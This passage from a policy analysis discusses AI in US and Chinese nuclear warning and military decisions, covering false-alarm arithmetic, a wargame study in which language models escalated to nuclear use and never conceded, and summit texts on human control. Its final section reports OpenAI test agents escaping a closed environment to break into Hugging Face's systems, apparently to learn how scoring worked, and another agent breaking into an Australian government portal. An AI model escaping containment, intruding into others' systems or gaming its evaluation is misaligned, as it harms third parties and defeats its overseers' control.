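A calculation shows why the uncovered stages matter. Its figures are invented because the real ones are secret. In this example, a warning system makes 100,000 assessments a year. When there is no attack, it raises a false alarm once in 100,000 assessments. It detects 99% of real attacks, and the chance of an attack in a given year is 1 in 1,000.

- False alarms expected in a year: 100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1
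- Real alarms expected in a year: 1/1,000 × 0.99 = 0.00099
- Share of alarms that are real: 0.00099 ÷ 1.00099 ≈ 0.1%

The system is right 99,999 times out of 100,000 on an ordinary day, but about 999 of every 1,000 alarms it raises are false. Attacks are so rare that even a tiny error rate, over a huge number of quiet moments, produces far more false alarms than real ones. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten would raise the share of real alarms to about 1%. In a severe crisis, if the yearly chance of an attack were 1 in 10, about 9% of the original system's alarms would be real.

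A second sensor helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. The United States looks for confirmation from two kinds of sensor, such as an infrared satellite and a ground radar, before it treats a warning as reliable. If a second system also detects 99% of attacks and wrongly confirms one false alarm in 100, the chance that an alarm is real rises from 0.1% to about 9% once the second system confirms it. But that gain disappears if the same AI model reads both sensors, or if developers trained two models on the same material. No country has recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to rely on tests and simulations, and both models could misread the same unusual event.

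Having a person check the alarm is the usual safeguard proposed, but that person may still believe a false one. People who work with a reliable machine tend to accept its output even when other evidence contradicts it, a habit psychologists call automation bias. The officer in this example has watched the system handle tens of thousands of assessments correctly and may naturally trust the alarm too, although that record is no evidence that the alarm is right. There is also little time to check, since an intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour and one fired from a nearby submarine arrives sooner. An officer who sees only the system's own summary has nothing to check it against. The officer also has a strong reason to believe the alarm, because dismissing a real attack would leave the country undefended.

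People have resisted these pressures. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false, partly because the system was new and partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. A better system with a long record free of false alarms would have removed his reason to distrust the equipment. But officers may learn to ignore a system that gives many false alarms, and then miss a real one.

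### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have tried to study the advice stage with today's language models. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues let several models run countries in simplified conflicts. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* describes behaviour that was hard to predict and tended to escalate. The fullest test since then is Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

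In every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and separately chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from a list of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. The models received descriptions of the actions but no numbers. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

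In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level of escalation.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use | Strategic threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
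| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing, though the models sometimes reduced the violence. When one side took a nuclear step, the other backed down only about a quarter of the time. GPT-5.2's behavior differed most between games with and without a deadline. Without a deadline, it was cautious and lost all four of its games against the other models. With one, it used tactical weapons in every game and won six of eight. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

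Some of the escalation comes from the rules. The side that chose the more extreme action in a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and enough territory won the game. A model may therefore have escalated because that was a way to win. Each nuclear-level action also had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe. Accidents never made an action milder, and only the side that had one knew it was an accident.

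*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that these accidents caused two of the three all-out wars. Those two are GPT-5.2's entries in the last column, and only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. The post is right that this undercuts Payne's remark that GPT "proved willing" to go to the top of the ladder. But GPT-5.2 still does not look harmless, because the actions that the accidents escalated to all-out war were a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign.

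Panda and Reddie (2026) raise a different objection in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. They design wargames for human players, and they argue that a game between models yields data about models and very little about how people behave in a nuclear crisis. They find the escalation unsurprising because models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve at length but has much less on how to accept a defeat or end a war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on being believed, and models are not trained on the doubts that officials voice in private. This explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie did not test it. They are less careful about Payne's view of training with human feedback, which they present as a cause of escalation. He suggests that such training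 made GPT-5.2 more restrained until it faced a deadline.

Payne's games suggest that before officers rely on a model in a command system to list their options, it is worth testing whether the list ever includes a concession and whether the ranking changes when the prompt mentions a deadline. The games can't be used to estimate the chance that a real crisis turns nuclear. The tournament was small, had no human players for comparison, and gave the models no way to telephone the other capital, consult an ally or refuse an order. Payne writes that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and he expected newer versions to replace the three he tested soon.

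### Two ideas of a stable balance

Written American policy goes further than the Lima sentence. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. "Informing" covers the warning and advice that precede a decision, although a human in the loop may do no more than watch a screen. The defence act that Congress passed in December 2024 is more durable, because a president can replace a posture review at will. The act states as American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks on whether an order is genuine and the requirement for positive human action to carry out a president's decision. This provision is a declaration of policy and sets no penalty for a breach.

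The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, partly because it has told allies in Europe and Asia that it might use them in their defence. China has made that promise since its first nuclear test in 1964. For decades, in line with that promise, it kept a small arsenal, stored most warheads apart from the missiles, and planned to strike back only after absorbing an attack. A false alarm was less dangerous under that plan because Chinese leaders meant to wait for actual explosions.

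The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe a move towards what Chinese officers call early-warning counterstrike, in which China would launch once its sensors detected incoming missiles and before any of them landed. Beijing can argue that this is still retaliation, since the enemy has fired first. But if the alarm is false, China would be the first to use nuclear weapons, so keeping its pledge of no first use would depend on the accuracy of its warning system. American leaders have long had the option of launching on warning too, so both countries now have reason to care about how the other's software distinguishes a real missile from a false alarm.

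The two governments also disagree about what keeps the balance stable. Strategic stability usually means that neither side sees a gain in striking first. American officials have tended to seek it through forces that each side can count, limits that both accept and regular talks. Chinese strategists have put more weight on being certain that some of China's weapons would survive a first strike. Because a smaller force survives partly by staying hidden, they see calls for transparency as a demand by the stronger side to know where to aim. For the same reason, many of them worry less about AI ordering a launch than about American software that could find China's mobile missiles and submarines, and the Lima statement does not cover such software.

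China says it won't join talks on reducing nuclear weapons because its arsenal is smaller, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* explains. It would still be smaller with the 1,000 warheads that the Pentagon projects China will have by the end of the decade, a figure reported by the journalist Tom Ozimek. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons until it expired in February 2026, allowed each country 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers alone, and each had more in storage. American officials want China in any successor treaty because an arsenal of the projected size would be too large for the United States and Russia to ignore.

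### The Shenzhen declaration of November 2026

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin, the Russian president, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and issued a four-point declaration. The last point reaffirms that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and commits the three countries to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The other three concern the United Nations, supplies of refined fuel and the immunity of state officials. Global Times' *Full text* (2026) reprints the declaration in full, and it does not mention AI. *Putin, Trump, Xi adopt Peace Declaration*, a summary by the Russian state agency TASS, describes the same four points and does not mention AI either.

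On the day the document came out, the Guardian was unsure whether it was a joint declaration or a Chinese communiqué, according to HotNews.ro's Romanian report *Ce prevede „declarația de pace” în patru puncte difuzată de China*. All three governments then published similar versions, which differ mainly in the order of the names, according to Ozimek. This makes the document's status clearer than that of the Lima sentence, which exists only in each side's account of a meeting.

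The statement has little substance, however. The Korea Times noted that the promised dialogue has no timetable, and quoted Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, who welcomed the sentence on nuclear war but wanted "action on disarmament diplomacy". Putin conceded that the text set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. Xi told the other two that nuclear weapons should be banned and completely destroyed, a long-standing Chinese position that requires little of Beijing while the larger arsenals remain. Wang Yi said that officials would keep coordinating at working level.

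The sentence on nuclear war goes back to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in the 1980s, and the three countries had repeated it with Britain and France in a joint statement of January 2022. Each government also said in that statement that it intended to maintain and strengthen its measures against the unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons. A launch set off by a faulty alarm would be an unintended use, so the 2022 text is more relevant to AI in warning systems than the 2026 text is, though neither mentions AI.

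Trump told NBC in Shenzhen that he and Xi had agreed guardrails on AI were good. They discussed this and military decisions in their separate conversation. It is not settled where the two governments will discuss AI in nuclear command, because the founding text for the officials who will discuss nuclear risks gives them no mandate on AI, and the one for the dialogue led by Bessent and He gives it no mandate on nuclear weapons.

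### Could the two governments go further?

Sun Chenghao has suggested taking the Lima sentence to the United Nations. That would bring in more countries, but the sentence would still not cover the warning and advice that come before a nuclear decision. To cover them, the two governments could add the Seoul document's wording and promise human control over actions that inform the decision as well. The United States has already accepted that wording. China turned it down in 2024 and would have to accept it while its own forces are coming to depend more on early warning.

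A ban on AI in warning systems would be a mistake even if both sides wanted one, because better software could reduce false alarms. In the example above, a tenfold improvement would cut them from one a year to one every ten years. A rule limiting how alarms are used would be more useful. Each government could declare that an AI assessment will never be the only basis for a nuclear order, that a second sensor with separate software must confirm it, and that officers will see the underlying data as well as the AI's conclusion. These commitments would not reduce either arsenal, so China's objection about arsenal size would not apply.

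The LessWrong post raises the idea of a neutral AI system that could veto a nuclear launch but never start one. It might stop a leader who had panicked. But it would also take part of the decision away from people, which is hard to reconcile with human control as Biden and Xi described it, and a government that feared its opponent might tamper with the veto would not install it. A system that only advised waiting, and that a leader could overrule, would avoid both problems.

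All these proposals are hard to verify. Inspecting a rival's military software is already difficult, and an inspector who learned how a warning system recognises an attack would also learn something about how to fool it or hide from it. Neither government could tell before a crisis whether the other's leader was keeping the promise made in Lima.

Outsiders can check some related measures. China could publish a domestic rule on human control that foreigners could compare with the American one, though they could not confirm that officers followed it. Advance notice of missile tests is easier to verify, because the other country's satellites can detect the launch. Notice also reduces the risk of a false alarm, since a warning officer who expects a missile at a given hour is less likely to mistake it for an attack. China gave Washington some notice before it fired an intercontinental missile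 into the Pacific in September 2024, but the two governments have no standing agreement to notify each other of every test.

Sharing warning data would go a step further, but the record is poor. In June 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow where their officers would compare reports of missile launches. It never opened, even though the two countries had decades of experience with arms control. China and the United States have much less such experience together, and could begin with something smaller, such as comparing how each side trains its officers to question an alarm. They could use old cases like Petrov's, because these reveal nothing about the systems either country uses now.

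## The 2026 understanding that humans stay involved in military decisions

The only public source for what Trump and Xi agreed about military AI in Shenzhen is a television interview Bessent gave to CNBC on 20 November 2026. VOA reported the following week that no written statement from the talks included the agreement.

### Bessent's words and China's readout

Bessent put the agreement in three ways during the interview, which The Straits Times quotes:

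- Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These are different rules. A rule for "any" military decision would cover a supply timetable drawn up by software, while a rule for "major" actions would not. A rule about launching applies only to the start of an operation, so a general could order an offensive in person and let AI run it for a week. The phrase "decisions that SI makes" is also odd, because it implies that the machine decides and a person need only take some part. Bessent was speaking on television and may have meant the same thing each time, but without a text, outsiders cannot tell which version Xi accepted.

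Bessent used the word "involved" for the role of humans, but some reports made the agreement sound firmer. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report, states that the leaders agreed AI should "never" take major military action autonomously. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* describes people as "in charge".

China's readout does not mention military decisions. In Xinhua's version, Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". That covers far more than armed forces, and "control" is stronger than "involvement", because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. The readout also attributes the statement to Xi alone, although it uses "the two sides agreed" for the planned action plan on the relationship. A Chinese official could therefore maintain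 that Xi was stating China's view, not a joint agreement. After Lima, by contrast, both governments published the point about nuclear weapons, as Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported.

Beijing may have left military decisions out of its summit summary because it thinks human control of AI already includes them, or because it did not want to announce a limit on its army there. Alternatively, Bessent may have described a general remark by Xi as an agreement. He had some reason to, since he was presenting it as one of the trip's major achievements. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, found that the trip had mostly produced agreements to keep talking.

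On the same day as Bessent's interview, Trump told reporters at the White House that AI might be "too super", so "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some ...". He did not explain what the guardrails would restrict or when officials would negotiate them. Trump was describing something the two governments would do later, whereas Bessent described an existing agreement. It is unclear from Trump's remark whether the rule on military decisions is the first of these guardrails or a separate matter.

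### "Major", "involved" and "autonomous"

TechRadar noted that the two governments still had to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.

"Major" could refer to the size of an operation, its target or its consequences. *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, defines strategic risks as increased risks of armed conflict or the threat of nuclear war. Under a test based on that definition, an action would be major if it made war more likely. This test suits the purpose of the understanding better than counting troops or missiles, which would miss a single shot at a patrol aircraft. But an officer has to apply the test before acting, and such a shot can look minor until the crew dies.

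Engineers and lawyers usually distinguish three arrangements for human involvement, which Sun Chenghao discusses in a response to Melanie Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person's approval. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, it acts unsupervised. Bessent's word "involved" covers the first two and, on a generous reading, could cover the third, because someone had to switch the machine on. Sun adds that many systems described as having a human in or on the loop give that person only formal approval and little real chance to intervene.

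The two governments have defined "autonomous" very differently. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, in its January 2023 edition, calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such a weapon is still autonomous if someone is watching it. China gave a much narrower description in a 2018 paper for talks at the United Nations, with five features:

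- The weapon is lethal.
- No human intervenes or exercises control during the whole task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns and expands its abilities in ways that exceed human expectations.

In 2022 China used this list to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and proposed accepting others that stay under human control. A drone that chooses its own targets but can be recalled is autonomous by the Pentagon's definition and acceptable by China's. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five features, since it would also endanger its owner. If Xi had the Chinese definition in mind, he gave up almost nothing, while Trump, if he had the American one in mind, promised to restrict weapons that the US Navy has used for decades. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an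 Overhaul* that the Pentagon's own push for AI weapons has exposed a lack of agreement on the term.

### Four systems

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that people still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he said. The table shows how a loose and a strict reading of the understanding would apply to four kinds of system that armed forces already use or soon could.

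| System | Is it enough if a person launches or supervises it? | What if a person must approve each attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile-defence interceptor on automatic | Yes | It breaks the rule, unless defensive fire is never "major" |
| Drone swarm that picks its own targets | Yes | It breaks the rule |
| Software that nominates targets | Yes | It complies if the officer can really say no |
| AI agent in a cyber operation | Yes | It breaks the rule if the operation is both "military" and "major" |

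Interceptors are the easiest case. A radar 20 metres above the water can first detect a missile skimming 5 metres above the waves at a distance of about 28 kilometres. The missile arrives in about 90 seconds at 300 metres per second, or about 30 seconds at 900 metres per second. Crews can therefore switch their defences to automatic, and the software then selects incoming objects and fires until someone turns it off. The understanding almost certainly allows automatic mode, because an officer chose it and neither navy would give up such a defence. One objection is that defensive fire can have major results. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot crews, trained to trust a largely automatic system, shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. The same mistake involving Chinese jets over the Taiwan Strait would be a major incident.

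The swarm is a harder case. Suppose an officer sends 200 armed drones into a marked area for an hour, with orders to destroy air-defence radars. The drones divide the search among themselves and attack whatever looks like a radar. Bessent's sentence about launching permits this, since a human launched the swarm, but his sentence about autonomy probably does not, because destroying an air-defence network is often the first step in an air campaign. The Pentagon could field the swarm under its 2023 directive after a senior review, and China's list would not exclude it as long as someone could call the drones back. Lawyers could also disagree about whether the attack counts as 200 minor actions, since each drone destroys one vehicle, or as a single major one.

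Software that nominates targets complies with any literal reading of the understanding, because it doesn't fire weapons. The Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) lists Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems and Palantir's MetaConstellation among those deployed in active conflicts. But the officer who approves a target may review it only briefly. Israeli officers told *+972 Magazine* in 2024 that they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name from Lavender before approving an attack. The Israeli military responded that its analysts had to examine each target independently. How closely an officer can examine each target depends largely on how many the software nominates. On a 12-hour shift, one officer can give 60 nominations 12 minutes each, but 1,200 nominations only 36 seconds each. A strict reader would say that at 36 seconds the software is deciding. However, software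 can also catch errors that tired officers miss, for example by comparing a target with a public map that shows a school there, so a rule against it could lead to more deaths.

Bessent's wording is hardest to apply to the cyber agent. An officer might order an agent into a port's computers to copy shipping records. The agent could then find a route into the regional power company and shut down a control server to cover its tracks, cutting power to half a city. Copying the records is spying, which the understanding does not seem to cover. Cutting the power is plainly major if judged by its effects, but no person chose to do it. A government could argue that this was not a military decision, particularly if a civilian intelligence service such as China's Ministry of State Security ran the agent. The American directive does not help, because its rules on weapons exclude cyber capabilities. The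 sensible reading would forbid the agent to disrupt anything without fresh approval, but both governments would have to put that in writing.

### What the two militaries plan

American rules have never required a person to approve every shot. The 2023 directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and some autonomous weapons need senior approval before development and again before fielding. The word "appropriate" allows for an interceptor that fires automatically. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, points out that this standard falls well short of the "meaningful human control" that campaigners want.

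American policy moved towards more autonomy in the months before Shenzhen. According to NDTV, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without telling the public. The revised doctrine describes a future shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them and a human monitors. It adds that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The passages on autonomy are in a chapter about the future, so they do not permit such systems now, and the document also warns against relying too heavily on AI output. Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", which raises the same problem as "major".

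In June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The 2023 wording may therefore no longer reflect American policy. The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the update could signal a major change. The firm also reported that the memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Anthropic had already clashed with the Pentagon over such a limit, because it held that its models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

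On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which a four-star officer would lead, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports, which would give it some of the army's or navy's powers over buying and staffing. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo dated 30 November, ten days after Bessent's interview, and describes it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The memo sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for sending Trump a choice of commander and 1 October 2027 for the command's first working capability. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does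 not act.

The command's approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, is to build large numbers of cheap unmanned systems quickly. That is consistent with Bessent's account, because an unmanned aircraft can have a remote pilot. But a military that buys drones by the tens of thousands cannot give each one a pilot, so the plan creates steady pressure to let software make more of the decisions.

China has published no rulebook comparable to the American directive. It has told the United Nations that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it defines narrowly, but not on developing them. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications*, Qi (2026), who teaches at Peking University, writes that Xi has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization" of the armed forces, meaning the spread of AI through weapons, intelligence and command, and wants the forces basically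 modernised by 2035. Liao told VOA that the People's Liberation Army hopes to gain an advantage by deciding and acting faster than its opponents.

The Communist Party's insistence on absolute control of the army might make Xi reluctant to hand decisions to a machine. It might also make him prefer software that headquarters can inspect over junior officers who act on their own initiative. Either way, both armies want to shorten the time between seeing a target and hitting it, and having a person carefully consider each decision lengthens that time. Qi worries that a high-speed battlefield could leave human commanders unable to keep up or "seduce" them into escalating an isolated incident.

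### Military AI at international summits

Neither government has been consistent in wider international forums. The Netherlands hosted the first summit on responsible military AI in The Hague in February 2023, followed by South Korea in Seoul in September 2024 and Spain in A Coruña in February 2026. The US government also wrote its own political declaration.

| Document | Who endorsed it | United States | China |
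|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 governments | Yes | Yes |
| US-led political declaration, 2023 | Nearly 60 governments by late 2024 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for action, Seoul, 2024 | About 60 governments | Yes | No |
| Declaration, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries attending | No | No |

Signatories to the American declaration, which is not binding, pledge to use military AI lawfully and to build in safeguards against accidents, bias and unintended escalation. Qi finds China's own position papers similar in spirit, since they also call for prudence and human control. China may have refused to join more because the United States wrote the declaration than because of its content, given that China prefers to negotiate such rules at the United Nations.

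The American position changed later. Breaking Defense's *To Compete with China on Military AI, U.S. Should Set the Standards* (2025) says that the Biden administration worked hard to shape international norms for military AI, and that Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 largely left them out. At A Coruña, Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine were among those that endorsed 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons and clear chains of command. The United States did not endorse them. Nine months later, its Treasury secretary announced a similar principle, agreed with China alone. Trump's officials object to international bodies constraining American technology, so they may find a loose promise between two presidents easier to accept. That promise does not cover any other country that builds armed drones.

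### Which dangers to tackle first

American and Chinese experts had been working on these questions for seven years by then. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua CISS have run unofficial talks on AI and national security since October 2019, after experts from both sides met at a forum in Beijing that July. They had held 11 rounds by January 2025, according to *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), the transcript of a public Brookings event. Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks at Brookings, said that norms on nuclear weapons had begun between two rivals and then spread, and that he had hoped norms on AI would do the same. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who leads the American group, pointed out that the participants had agreed on human control of nuclear launches before Biden and Xi endorsed it in Lima.

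The participants found that they were using the same words for different things, so each side's experts wrote their own glossary, and neither side had to accept the other's definitions. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* is the American one. The officials who take over the Shenzhen understanding could define "major", "involved" and "autonomous" in the same way in a few weeks. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher, said at the Brookings event that the group had also struggled to say which risks AI itself creates, because some of the dangers people raised were older cybersecurity problems that AI made worse.

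Sisson, who works at Brookings, divides a military crisis that starts with AI into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. The cause can be a technical failure, such as a model error that engineers may or may not be able to find, or a distorted signal from the natural world. It can also be a government disrupting or destroying another country's systems, on purpose or by accident. The harmed country may then respond with its own AI systems, which can also fail and make the crisis worse.

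She does not say which crisis should come first. She offers three ways for the two governments to decide:

- **Risk**: multiply how likely a crisis is by how serious it would be.
- **Volume**: count the scenarios in which a type of system could start a crisis.
- **Time**: start with the systems closest to military use.

Sisson admits that each method has faults. A 1-in-100 chance of 10,000 deaths and a 1-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths both come to 100 expected deaths, so the order depends entirely on the estimated probabilities, and there is no accepted way to estimate them. Counting scenarios misses those that no one has imagined. Ranking by time depends on forecasts of product development. The methods can also produce different rankings. Target-nominating software would come first by time, because armies already use it, while cyber agents might come first by volume, because they can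 reach so many kinds of computer. Sun suggests giving most of the attention to mature systems and some to immature ones that could suddenly become usable. That seems the most practical answer, since officials can at least see which systems the other side has fielded.

Xiao (2025), in a reply with the same title, doubts that a better ranking alone can achieve much between the two countries. She describes a security dilemma, the political scientist John Herz's idea that when one state arms to protect itself, its rival cannot be sure of its intentions and arms too, leaving both less safe. By this account, Beijing sees a threat in Hegseth's new command, which Washington considers defensive, and Washington sees the Chinese army's drive for faster decisions in the same way. Xiao wants both sides to stop treating the contest as a struggle for survival, name the areas in which they will not cooperate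 and stop enlarging them, and work together on less sensitive questions of AI safety. She thinks a technical discussion of Sisson's ranking would be a good start.

Her diagnosis of a security dilemma explains much of the suspicion, but her remedy is less convincing. She calls rebuilding basic trust the only viable path, yet rivals have often agreed on precautions because they did not trust each other. Qi disputes the diagnosis itself. A security dilemma assumes that both states mainly want to be safe, but he writes that each also hopes to use AI to change the balance in its favour. If he is right, reassurance will not be enough, because each side's fear is partly justified.

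Six months before Shenzhen, Sun's *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026) recommended deepening the principles the two governments already shared before rushing into substantive military talks or technical cooperation. He advised caution because he expected neither military to show the other much. He suggested extending the nuclear principle to other strategic weapons and letting unofficial talks work out which ones. Chen and Chen's *Chinese and US experts agree* reported that Sun said in Hong Kong that tensions had already made cooperation "logically difficult", but that military AI rules could still be common ground.

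The presidents followed part of this advice by agreeing on a principle without settling the details, but their principle is far wider than the one Sun proposed. Officials could list the "other strategic systems" in Sun's proposal, while the presidents' phrase, "major military actions", could include nearly anything in a war.

### A promise nobody can inspect

The main objection to the understanding is that neither country could catch the other breaking it. Kahl, in his response to Sisson, writes that software with military uses can sit on civilian networks as well as military ones, and that even an analyst who knows a drone is military cannot tell by watching it whether it uses AI. Inspectors would learn the systems' weaknesses, as they would with nuclear warning software. A demonstration would not prove much, because an engineer could show visitors a drone that waits for human approval and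 turn that setting off after they left.

Sceptics of unverified rules have a serious example in the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then built an enormous secret weapons programme. Supporters can point to an agreement from the same year in which the American and Soviet navies set rules for dangerous manoeuvres at sea. It also had no inspectors, and it worked fairly well. Compliance with a rule on human involvement is harder to observe, though, because a crew can see how close another ship comes but not whether a person approved a shot.

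Kahl suggests steps that would be worth taking even without verification. He proposes that the two sides notify each other of exercises with drone swarms, exchange documents, but not code, on how they test military AI, and agree on how to communicate when a system does something unintended. He also wants both to promise that a person will authorise any use of weapons in peacetime and in routine encounters, such as when a fighter intercepts a patrol plane or one ship shadows another.

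That last promise is much narrower than Bessent's, and more likely to be kept. If an American squadron requires a person's approval before a drone fires during an intercept, the chance of an accidental American shot falls whatever China does. The rule adds a delay of perhaps ten seconds, which is acceptable on a routine patrol. The promise needs little checking there because it mainly protects the country making it. In a war over Taiwan, the same delay might lead to the loss of a ship, and each side would suspect that the other had already dropped the rule. The promise would then need a great deal of checking, because keeping it could put a country's forces at a disadvantage. The Shenzhen understanding covers both situations with one sentence, so it is probably most useful in the encounters that happen every week and least useful in the major operations that Bessent named.

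A shared expectation of human control can also do harm. If American officers trust that a Chinese officer authorizes every shot, and a Chinese drone fires because of a software fault, they will be more likely to conclude that someone in China ordered the attack. The two sides would need a quick way to tell each other that a machine had failed. Qi proposes a channel for establishing whether an anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading" and leaving the question of blame for later. Sun wants such channels to include technical means of telling a real malfunction from a hostile act, because a government that had attacked on purpose would have a reason to blame the software.

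## The incident channel, tested on the AI agent break-ins of 2026

A message of that kind could go through the incident channel. But the September texts that created the channel give it only one sentence each, and Bessent did not explain how it would work when he announced the American proposal, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Two break-ins earlier in 2026 give an idea of what the channel would have to handle. In each, agents that OpenAI was testing got into other people's computers, and the company found out only afterwards.

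### Two break-ins

On 11 July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and broke into the computers that run Hugging Face's public service. The attack lasted until 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, according to OpenAI's August technical report. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated separately. It found that the roughly 700 attackers belonged to a group of about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. An investigator who saw only Hugging Face's computers would probably not have guessed that motive.

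The Australian case was smaller and began earlier. On 18 June an OpenAI agent without a public model's usual safeguards was researching medical spending for an internal test. After trying and failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. There it opened public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the episode from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or passwords, deleted data or kept a way back in. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported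 at the time.

Hugging Face knew about the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. In Australia, the government learned of the intrusion from OpenAI. An incident channel therefore has to let a government ask about an intrusion it has found, as well as report one that its own companies have caused.

### What the channel needs, and what exists

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told *World Weekly*, a programme on Chinese state television, that the company had discussed something like a "red phone" between the United States and China. Setting up the line would be easier than putting the rest of the channel in place. The table lists what else the channel needs and what each country had by late 2026.

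| Requirement | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| A duty on companies to report | No federal duty specific to AI; some state laws | Broad safety duties for developers; network operators must report serious cyber incidents |
| A threshold for telling the other government | Proposed: a threat to national security | No official proposal made public |
| A named office | None announced | None announced |
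| A message format | None published | None published |
| A time limit | None at federal level | Hours for serious cyber incidents at home; none for telling Washington |
| Protection for sensitive facts | None published | None published |

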